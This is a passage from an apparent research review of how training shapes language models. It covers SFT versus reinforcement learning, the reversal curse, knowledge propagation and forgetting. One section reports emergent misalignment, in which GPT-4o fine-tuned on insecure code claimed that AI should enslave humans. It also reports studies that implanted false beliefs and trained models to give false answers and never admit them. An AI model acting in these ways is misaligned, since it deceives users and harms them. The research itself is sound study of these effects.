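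Training can also use the feedback to get a new answer from the model instead of rescoring the old one. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model revises its answer after a critique and is then trained to give the revised answer on the first attempt. SD-Zero, a method listed in the self-distillation survey *A Brief Overview* (2026), is similar, but the model revises its answer based only on whether the first one was right.

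In all these methods, feedback helps only if the model can use it. "Division by zero on line 73" helps a model only if it can trace where the zero came from. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that this limits how far self-distillation can go, because the student keeps improving while nothing trains the teacher to interpret feedback better. STRIDE's frozen verifiers had the same weakness, and training the verifier alongside the solver gave better results than any frozen version.

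## Does training on rewards generalise better than training on examples?

Most of the tests so far resembled the training problems. Developers also want a model to handle out-of-distribution problems, which differ from its training data in some respect, such as a changed rule or a different subject. Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning prepares a model for such problems and SFT doesn't. This belief comes in large part from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model under one set of rules and tested it under another.

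### A card game and a walk through New York

In their card game, General Points, the model gets four cards and has to write a formula that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. Under the training rule, which every prompt spelled out, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. Under the test rule they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every test hand contained at least one of them. For example, if the hand is an ace, a 3, a king and a 6, the formula 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 works under the training rule, but under the test rule the king counts as 13 and the model needs a different formula, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

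In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through city streets, one action at a time. It was trained on routes in New York with compass directions ("northeast") and tested with relative ones ("slightly left"). Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images of the cards or the street.

The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. After a first round of SFT, the team continued from the same point with either more SFT or PPO, using equal computation. The results under the changed rules, in per cent, were:

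| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The card figures are shares of hands solved. The navigation figures are shares of single steps that matched the expert's, which is a much easier standard than finishing a route. In the version with images, neither method completed more than 1 per cent of routes. In all four rows, SFT lowered the score by more than reinforcement learning raised it, so most of the gap between the two methods comes from the drop under SFT.

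Reinforcement learning did better when only the appearance changed. After training on black cards, the model's score on red ones rose from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7 per cent with SFT. On 18 routes in nine cities around the world, reinforcement learning raised the number of successes from 3 (16.7 per cent) to 14 (77.8 per cent), while SFT lowered it by one, to 2 (11.1 per cent).

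Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed SFT first. Without it, the base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the grading program couldn't extract an answer, and every run failed. But when too much SFT had reduced a model to less than 1 per cent of steps correct under the changed rule, reinforcement learning didn't restore its score.

The two methods also trained on different kinds of text. Each SFT example paired a prompt with a perfect final answer and no reasoning. In reinforcement learning on the card game, the model could try up to five times, and a message about each failure went into the context for the next attempt. When the team limited the model to one attempt, reinforcement learning raised the score under the changed rule by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points when the limit was ten. To check whether the different training text explained why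 SFT generalised worse, the team ran SFT on examples whose prompts included failed attempts and the messages about them. The score under the changed rule still fell, and the team concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself and not from the data.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on ordinary benchmarks. As Lin and colleagues describe the findings, models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while models trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that don't involve reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning also stayed closer to their starting point, which matters for how much they forget old abilities.

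### Instructions that never change

In the original card experiment, the sentence about face cards was the same in every training prompt. A model that ignores this sentence and always treats a king as 10 has the same SFT loss as a model that reads it. Lin and colleagues suspected that SFT models had stopped reading the parts of the prompt that never varied.

They tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and some test prompts replaced these words with the digits 1 to 4. After SFT on answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and none of those that used digits. It solved 93 per cent in a fake version of the digit test, where the prompt asked for digits but the grader accepted only the old words. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it kept answering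 in words when the prompt asked for digits.

The remedy was to name the four moves with different random words in each training example, so that the model could predict the answer only by reading the instructions. It then solved 89 per cent of the puzzles with digits. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also helped, but less.

For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards in a similar way. They also tried SFT on answers with worked reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B solved the following percentages of hands:

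| Training | Face cards count as 10 | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Training on varied rules solved most of the problem when face cards counted as 5, but did almost nothing for the original experiment's rule, which brings in numbers above 10 that never occurred in training. A model that has learned to read the rule still has to find a formula with unfamiliar numbers, and without written reasoning it must do this before writing the first symbol. Worked reasoning raised the score from 0 to 86 per cent even with a fixed rule, so the lack of reasoning probably mattered more in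 the card game than the lack of varied rules.

This is strong evidence that SFT can do more than memorise, but weaker evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better, because the worked reasoning came from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline was also unreliable. With Llama on Sokoban, it solved only 43 per cent of the ordinary puzzles, against 99 per cent for SFT on worked reasoning, so beating it there proves little. Reinforcement learning kept a clear lead on the five-card problems.

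Frozen prompts also can't fully explain the original contrast. The models trained with reinforcement learning saw the same fixed rule and could still follow a new one, even though rewards didn't require them to read the rule any more than demonstrations did. They may have kept this ability because they trained on their own text, so training had less to change.

### Stopping too early

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that Huan and colleagues trained for only a few passes through the data. Ren and Wang's team first reproduced the earlier result by training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, which Qwen3-32B had written and an automatic check had approved. After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in other subjects and was worse at following instructions.

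When training continued for eight passes, scores on programming, science and instruction-following fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Response length was a rough sign of the stage of training. The model's early responses were very long and kept exploring unproductive paths, but they later became shorter and more accurate.

More passes also mean more updates, so Ren and colleagues compared two models trained with the same number of updates and the same total number of examples, counting repeats. One model saw 2,500 problems eight times and the other saw 20,000 problems once. The model with repeated problems scored 59.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the other scored 46.8 and the base model 44.1. Clear overfitting appeared only after the researchers doubled both the number of passes and the learning rate and kept that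 rate constant.

The choice of training data made as much difference as the length of training. The percentages for Qwen3-14B after the full eight passes were:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions, final summaries only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
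| NuminaMath, a public dataset | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on long reasoning about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, improved the model's programming and science. The game contains no facts about either subject, so the model must have learned something more general from the text. Ren and colleagues suggest it learned habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Training on NuminaMath's solutions, which they consider low in quality, made the model worse at everything in the table. They also criticise the quality of the data used for probability-weighted SFT, so plain SFT may have been a weak baseline in that comparison.

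Generalisation also depended on the model's strength. Weaker models trained on the same long solutions gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. They tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits. This could explain why earlier experiments, many of which used small or older models, found so little transfer.

These results show that SFT on mathematics can improve a model in other subjects. But improving on the base model is a lower standard than matching reinforcement learning, and the solutions came from a stronger model. Solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, gave similar results.

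### Matching the number of answers

Comparisons of reinforcement learning and SFT usually give both methods the same prompts. But a reinforcement learning run with eight rollouts per prompt trains on eight times as many answers as an SFT run with one demonstration per prompt. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of giving SFT as many answers as reinforcement learning.

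Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 42.7 to 50.9. Its average on twelve other benchmarks, which covered science, planning, Chinese exams and common sense, among other things, rose from 33.8 to 43.8.

For SFT, they collected answers from two sources. One was the model they had just trained with GRPO, and the other was Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. With one correct answer per problem, SFT on either source did about as well as GRPO in mathematics but worse on the general tests. They then enlarged the datasets in stages. Matching the number of correct rollouts in the GRPO run took 39,623 answers and brought the general average close to GRPO's. Matching the total took another 98,641 answers, all of them wrong. The general averages were:

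| Training | Number of answers | General average |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.8 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, answers from the GRPO model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, answers from the GRPO model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% GRPO model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |
| GRPO | about 138,000 | 43.8 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise even better than reinforcement learning, but their results better support the claim that it can do equally well. The mixture's 0.6-point lead is about one standard error, counting only the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions, and the team did not measure how much scores vary between training runs. When they repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for GRPO.

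In a smaller result, SFT with one answer per problem did better on the general tests when the team kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during GRPO. GRPO skips the unsolved problems automatically.

They argue that more answers help because larger datasets contain more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each answer, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and found 138. The GRPO model's answers covered 101 methods with one answer per problem and 132 with eight. Training on data without the rarer methods made the model less likely to use them. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that spans many subjects, it used them in 40 correct responses, compared with 108 when the training data included them. This is evidence that the training data affects which methods a model uses, but not direct evidence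 that the rare methods caused the gain in the general average, because a model that answers fewer questions correctly for any reason will also have fewer correct responses that use rare methods.

They also prove, for a one-layer transformer after a single update, that reinforcement learning learns all correct methods equally while SFT favours the common ones. The SFT result follows because SFT pulls the model toward the frequencies in its training text. The reinforcement learning result assumes the model starts with no preference among the methods. A pretrained model has strong preferences, and a policy gradient most strongly reinforces the methods the model already uses often. So the proof probably overstates how well reinforcement learning preserves variety.

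### Copying a model that rewards had already trained

The data on which SFT matched GRPO came from the GRPO model, so the result still depended on reinforcement learning. Both models started from the same base model, and SFT on so many of the GRPO model's answers pulls the second model toward giving each answer as often as the GRPO model does, so it is unsurprising that the two ended up similar. Adding wrong answers may have helped because it made the sample more like what the GRPO model writes.

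Hou and colleagues prefer not to call this distillation, because they chose the numbers of right and wrong answers themselves and tested the model outside mathematics. The experiment shows that ordinary SFT can copy the general gains after reinforcement learning has produced them, but not that SFT would have produced them on its own. SFT on the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B scored 7 points below GRPO on the smaller model and 2.8 points below it on Qwen3-8B-Base.

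### Scores below guessing

Part of the gap in the general average may have little to do with reasoning. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so blind guessing should score at least 10 per cent. The base model scored 9.2 per cent and the GRPO model 45.7 per cent. The SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1 per cent.

Random guessing would score higher than 1.1 per cent, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the result. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most of the responses, perhaps because they ended in an unexpected form or ran into a length limit. The pattern is the same on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the test, where the base model scored 21.0 per cent, compared with 31.8 after GRPO and 0.8 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. Without these two tests, GRPO's lead over SFT, measured with one answer per problem, falls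 from about 9 points to 3 when SFT trains on Qwen3-14B's answers, and from 5 points to 1.6 when it trains on the GRPO model's own.

Ren and colleagues' results also suggest that SFT on a stronger model's mathematics solutions needn't ruin a model's MMLU-Pro score. Training on long solutions raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 55.2 to 69.5 per cent. They used a newer base model and more passes through the data, so the comparison isn't exact, but the SFT loss clearly doesn't always cause a drop to 1.1 per cent.

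The same doubt applies to the gains from GRPO. Four of the twelve tests account for nearly nine tenths of its improvement in the general average. They are the two MMLU-Pro tests, a planning test and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks on which the base model scored 10.9 per cent. On five of the other eight, GRPO changed the score by a point or less. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from the model learning to end with an answer that a program can read, which would reveal existing knowledge without adding ability beyond the base model's. That would still help users who ask for a multiple-choice letter, but it would not be a transfer of mathematical reasoning to other subjects such as biology.

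### Which difference matters?

Four differences between the methods could explain why reinforcement learning often generalises better: who wrote the training text, how many different answers it contains, how training uses wrong answers, and the loss.

Hou and colleagues best isolate the effect of who wrote the training text, because they trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers from two sources with the same loss. The 7-point difference between those runs is far larger than the uncertainty from the tests. Some of the difference may still come from answer format, since the published averages for the large datasets aren't broken down by test.

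To isolate the effect of the number of different answers, they kept computation nearly constant. In one run, the model went through the 39,623 correct answers three times. In others, it went through half of the full dataset twice, a quarter four times or an eighth eight times. The general average was lower in these runs than after one pass through the full dataset, so the benefit of the extra answers did not come only from extra training steps.

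This seems to contradict the finding that training on 2,500 problems eight times works better than training on 20,000 problems once. But Hou and colleagues' full dataset has about eight different answers to each problem, so a model already sees each problem about eight times in one pass. Both results would make sense if a model benefits from seeing the same problem repeatedly and benefits more when the answers differ. This is only a guess, because the datasets also differ in size and in the length of their solutions.

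Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones left the general average almost unchanged, at 43.4 instead of 43.7. Hou and colleagues had two language models check samples of the wrong answers, and the models rated the intermediate steps mostly correct in 91 and 82 per cent of cases. A model that imitates a solution with one slip near the end still learns the steps before it. But GRPO gives wrong answers negative weights, whereas SFT gives them a weight of 1, so an experiment that only imitates wrong answers doesn't test whether making them less likely helps a model generalise.

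None of these experiments isolates the effect of the loss. To do that, researchers would have to record every rollout from a reinforcement learning run and train a second model on the same text in the same order, changing only the weights the loss gives that text. Hou and colleagues came close to matching the amount of training data, but their SFT answers came from the finished model, while GRPO trained on answers from a model that was still changing. Work on probability-weighted SFT kept the text fixed and showed that the weights mattered, but it compared two ways of imitating demonstrations.

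Until somebody runs that experiment, the evidence suggests that generalisation depends more on the training text than on the loss. SFT generalised well when its examples contained worked reasoning, varied instructions and many different answers in a style close to the model's own. Reinforcement learning produces much of this anyway, because the model writes its own answers and tries each problem several times. A developer who already has such text can get much of the same benefit from SFT, but in the two experiments where SFT matched reinforcement learning, the text came from a model trained with rewards.

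## What else changes when one error is corrected?

Suppose a training step makes "Canberra" more likely after "The capital of Australia is". A person who learned this fact could also say which country has Canberra as its capital and where the Australian parliament meets. No standard stage of training requires the model to do the same, because each loss or reward scores one text at a time and doesn't compare the model's answers to different questions.

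Other answers do change, because the prompts share parameters. If the program takes a small step of size η on a response *y* to a prompt *x*, with weight *w*, the effect on some other response *y′* to a prompt *x′* is approximately

$$\Delta \log p(y' \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\, w\; \nabla \log p(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. For a positive *w*, the second answer becomes more likely if both answers require the same parameters to move in the same direction, and less likely if they require opposite movements. If the gradients have almost nothing in common, the second answer's probability barely changes. The formula has no term for whether the second answer follows from the first, so the model's consistency depends on how the network happens to store what it has learned.

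### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested one of the simplest implications. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about them. Thirty facts always gave the name first and thirty always gave the description first, each in 30 wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements can be turned round. The largest GPT-3 model then answered the following percentages of new questions:

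| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Given a description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set, so it hadn't even partly learned the reverse. Larger models, different training settings and a dataset more than ten times the size made no difference. But when a statement was in the prompt, GPT-4 could easily reverse it.

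Real facts showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 per cent of the celebrities in the test. When Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it answered correctly 33 per cent of the time, even with ten tries per question. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data.

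Berglund and colleagues suggest that the gradient is "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A and not on any later need to predict A from B. In a toy model, the scores form a table with a column for each input name and a row for each output name. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises Bob's score in Alice's column and lowers the others. Answering the reverse question requires a high score for Alice in Bob's column, but that column gets no gradient because Bob was never the input. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a one-layer transformer, in which the weight from A to B can grow without the weight from B to A growing.

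A model is sometimes right not to reverse a sentence. "Canberra is a city" doesn't imply that a city is Canberra, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves can test for an inference the model shouldn't make.

Later work reduced the problem by changing what the model has to predict. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, 2026) hid parts of each sentence and trained models to restore them. On the invented celebrities, reversal accuracy rose from near zero to 86 per cent for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and to 45 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. When training never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, accuracy was zero on all three datasets in this comparison, so the model learned to answer with the name only if the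 name had been a training target. Its internal states for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart, which suggests that it stored them separately, though the tests could detect only simple, linear links between them.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept next-token prediction but added training sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". These contain no information about whom Alice married, but they make her name a prediction target. With 100 randomly matched couples, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went from getting no reversals right to getting about half right. The result was fragile, with accuracy nearly 100 per cent when the names were one-token numbers but 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help, and the models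 sometimes copied the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

The original experiment is now best read as evidence about what a single kind of update does. Most well-known facts appear in both orders in a large corpus, which hides the problem, so it is more likely to show up with rare or new facts.

### Does a new fact reach its implications?

Suppose a model learns from one document that Alice's husband is Bob and from another that Bob was born in Perth. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on separate invented facts like these. The models recalled each fact perfectly. When a question required two of the facts, such as where Alice's husband was born, they did well if they could write out their reasoning but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. Writing "Alice's husband is Bob" puts Bob's name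 in the context, where the model can use it to look up the second fact.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found the same weakness when only the first fact was new. Three models recalled the edited facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time and already knew 86 to 91 per cent of the second facts. Without written reasoning, they could combine two facts from pretraining about half the time. Combining a new fact with an old one was harder, and adding reasoning examples to the training data worked no better than adding paraphrases. The paper attributes this to cross-entropy, which trains the model to produce the new fact as an answer, whereas the second step needs that fact earlier in the computation, to look up the second fact.

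Putting the fact in the prompt avoids much of this. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the documents in its prompt. On multiple-choice questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model reversed nearly all the facts in the prompt and almost none of the fine-tuned ones. The gap was smaller when the facts formed a large hierarchy of invented animals and objects. Fine-tuning alone then produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the hierarchy pointed to the same answers. With either method, the model had trouble inferring the other properties of an animal or object when the documents gave only the larger category it belonged to.

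Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, made a similar comparison with 75 invented news items and five questions about the consequences of each. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters did well when the news item was in the prompt, but poorly when they were instead fine-tuned on it.

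A model can fail a test on a fact it has learned. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that a model could retrieve a trained fact through one form of request but not another.

Training on a fact can also have wider effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by fine-tuning it on 40,000 generated documents per fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The documents treated this as common knowledge in textbooks, news articles and academic papers. Afterwards, the model used the higher temperature when writing software for an oven, and the false fact affected its answers about bakery safety and its estimates of maintenance budgets. It usually held to such facts when a second model argued against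 them. A model that got the false facts only from its prompt also applied them widely, but often abandoned them when challenged.

Documents of many kinds worked better than paraphrases, so variety seems to have mattered. The documents were also based on a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including possible consequences, so some of the apparent spread may be direct training on those consequences. Facts that contradicted basic science were less stable. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Nothing in training, including the loss on the documents, penalised this inconsistency.

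In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied what determines which old knowledge a new fact can build on. They assigned an arbitrary animal to each continent and trained models on some places, such as Paris with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra". They then tested whether the models would give "crab" for Munich, which is also in Europe but was not in the training data. They ran this kind of test on 70 relations and eleven models. Some relations carried over to new cases and others didn't, even when the models could recall them equally well.

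The best predictor was whether a simple weighted sum of a model's internal numbers for "Munich" already predicted the continent before fine-tuning. Within each model, this measure had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with success on new cases. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text. This agrees with the gradient formula. If the model represents Paris and Munich with a common "Europe" component, an update for Paris changes weights that the model also uses for Munich. But the study didn't test whether altering the representations changes generalisation, so its evidence for a causal link is indirect.

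### Updates that spread too far

The best-known example of excessive spread is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Several open models also showed the effect, most clearly a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming.

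Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause this, and neither did fine-tuning on the insecure code when the user's request said it was for a computer security class. The second control is especially informative because the target code was the same and only the reason for writing it changed.

The leading explanation is that the update strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. Pretraining rewards a model for recognising what kind of person is writing, as it did for predicting "Sydney" after bad spelling. Strengthening the character of someone who secretly sabotages code lowers the loss on all 6,000 examples at once. Such a person probably gives bad advice on other subjects too, so the model's other answers also change. In the classroom version, a helpful teacher could have written the same code, so training on it does not favour a malicious character. Researchers at OpenAI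 supported this account in 2025 by finding an internal feature that is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on false facts can cause misalignment, just as fine-tuning on malicious code can. The effect appeared first with deliberately artificial falsehoods and then with realistic ones. The realistic test used 12 events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. The researchers wrote training data with a false outcome for each event, either telling the model to give the false answer and never admit it, or describing a world in which the false outcome had happened.

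Developers routinely train models on news that contradicts their earlier training data. A model can give the new answer the same low probability whether the update is true or false, so the training signal can be the same. If the contradiction itself causes the misalignment, ordinary updates carry some risk too. But the realistic experiment used false outcomes, so it doesn't show that true updates have this effect.

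Other work has found more specific side effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained on reactions that fit a belief about oneself, such as being worthless or incapable, without stating the belief as a lesson. In most of the models tested, training toward "worthless" made them 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than training toward the opposite belief. In a small Gemma model, the difference was 6.9 points. Models trained toward "incapable" answered "I don't know" more often, by 6.8 to 15.8 points in most cases. Training on the other pairs of beliefs changed these behaviours less, so a general negative tone can't explain the whole effect. It may explain some other changes, since models' confidence and their tendency to give up on hard problems changed with any negative belief.

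Developers could easily miss such changes. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that tests of edited facts usually check a preselected list of related facts. These tests can show whether the model updated the expected consequences, but not whether it corrupted a fact that nobody expected to be connected.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

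Training can also weaken old abilities without putting anything recognisable in their place. Kaplan and colleagues found this in SFT on unfamiliar facts. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) proposes more generally that a model forgets more the further training moves it from the original. The paper measures this distance as the KL divergence between the trained and original models' outputs on prompts from the new task, so a developer can compute it without testing the old abilities. It argues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT because, of the many ways to do a new task well, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model.

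Two equally accurate models can differ in their distance from the original model. Suppose the original answers "Canberra" with a probability of 0.2 and "It's Canberra" with a probability of 0.1, and is otherwise wrong. The closest model that is always right keeps the two answers in the same proportion, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Its KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.3), or 1.20. Suppose SFT instead uses a demonstration in an unusual style, to which the original gave a probability of 0.001. A model that always gives this answer is also always right, but its KL divergence from the original is log(1,000), or 6.9.

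Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends toward the first result, though it may also drop one of the two wordings. SFT moves the model toward the demonstrations. If those were the model's own correct answers, SFT would also end at a distance of 1.20, which is another reason to expect the source of the text to matter more than whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning.

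The damage to old facts depends on which old answers share parameters with the new ones, as well as on how far training moves the model's outputs. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places, realistic names did far more damage to old facts than random codes. The model learned both completely, and beforehand it had no more reason to link a code to a country than to link a name to one, so the two runs should have moved its outputs on the new task by similar amounts.

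Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, followed forgetting through SFT and then reinforcement learning. They used the card game from the previous section, with the same change of rule between training and testing. The percentages of test hands solved were:

| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
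| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |

While these scores fell, performance under the training rule kept improving, so a developer watching only the training task would have missed the problem. Reinforcement learning then reversed most of the drop, but neither model exceeded its earlier best. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities that SFT has damaged. Like Chu and colleagues, they also found that too much SFT causes damage that reinforcement learning can't repair.

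The Llama result is more convincing than the Qwen result. Jin and colleagues say that Llama regained up to 85 per cent of what it had lost, although the scores in the table give 75 per cent. Qwen's published percentages are consistent with a test of 234 hands. If the test was that size, Qwen's fall and recovery were six hands each, which could easily be chance. The researchers also used the test scores to pick the best point during SFT, which makes the later fall look larger. Results from two models on one card game don't show that reinforcement learning can only restore lost performance.

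They also looked for the damage in the parameters. Any weight matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength. During training, the strengths hardly changed, but the directions rotated. Restoring the strongest fifth of the directions, or the directions in the first quarter of the network's layers, recovered 70 to 80 per cent of performance under the changed rule. But the directions rotated by about the same amount in SFT and in reinforcement learning, so the size of the rotation doesn't show which stage did the damage and which repaired it. That is a reason to measure how far the model's outputs move instead, as Pari and colleagues do.

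### Byrnes on beliefs that turn out to be wrong

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in early 2025 that released language models have nothing comparable to the way people and scientific communities correct what they know. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can discard it permanently. Scientists take refuted ideas out of textbooks, and the next generation learns from the corrected versions. A released model can accumulate corrections within its context window, which he considers far more limited than changing its weights, or developers can train it again. It doesn't keep generating ideas, rejecting the bad ones and building on the rest indefinitely.

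A model can correct an error within a context, but doing so doesn't change its parameters. After writing "Sydney", it can correct the mistake and use "Canberra" in the rest of its answer, and the experiments with facts in prompts show that it can draw consequences from text in its context. The next conversation still begins with the same tendency to write "Sydney".

A correction can last for months if a program saves it in a memory file and puts it into later prompts. The model still has to retrieve the right note and follow it, even when its parameters make a different answer more likely. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept claims stated in their prompts and found that they still gave up these claims more easily under repeated challenge than claims trained into their weights. The claims were false, so the models were right to give them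 up, and a true correction might hold up better.

The third reply is to retrain the model on text it has written itself from the original documents. Lampinen and colleagues put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it write out reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning on the expanded data was nearly as accurate as putting the documents in the prompt. Park and colleagues had models write questions about each news item and answer them with the news in the prompt, then trained them on the questions and answers alone. In mathematics and coding, the larger models trained this way did nearly as well as when they had the news in the prompt. Training on paraphrases helped much less.

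When Park and colleagues put the news before the questions in the training text, the models learned almost nothing, so leaving it out was essential. With the news in the context, a model might already give the right answer a probability of 0.95, so the gradient on that answer's logit is only −0.05. Without the news, the probability might be 0.1 and the gradient −0.9. An unedited transcript of a model discovering and correcting its own mistake would therefore be poor training material, because the discovery makes everything after it easy to predict. Fine-tuning on the news also sometimes made models worse at using the same news in a prompt, although longer training often reversed this.

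Developers could also train for consistency directly. *Position* (2026), which argues for this, gives the example of a model learning the statement "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan". It measures consistency by whether the model also lowers the probability of statements that contradict the new one. Training on this measure would add the missing comparison between answers. But the Meiji statement is false, so a model that updated everything to agree with it would be wrong despite being consistent.

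These methods show that Byrnes's objection isn't a permanent limit on models that learn by gradient descent. They answer only part of it, because in each experiment the researchers chose the new information and ran the retraining. None of the experiments tested whether a model could find one of its own false beliefs, work out what else depended on it, and remove both from its weights.

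## Does the learning carry over to open-ended problems?

Researchers who retrain a model on its own inferences choose what it should learn and can check whether the model has learned it. Nobody yet knows the answer to an open problem, so what training can teach depends on who or what can recognise a good answer.

Suppose a mathematician tries to prove a conjecture that has been open for fifty years. There is no answer key, but if the proof is in a formal language, a program can check every step, and training could reward a valid proof. If the mathematician instead writes a paper explaining why a field is stuck, only experts can judge it, so a reward would have to come from them or from a reward model trained on their judgments.

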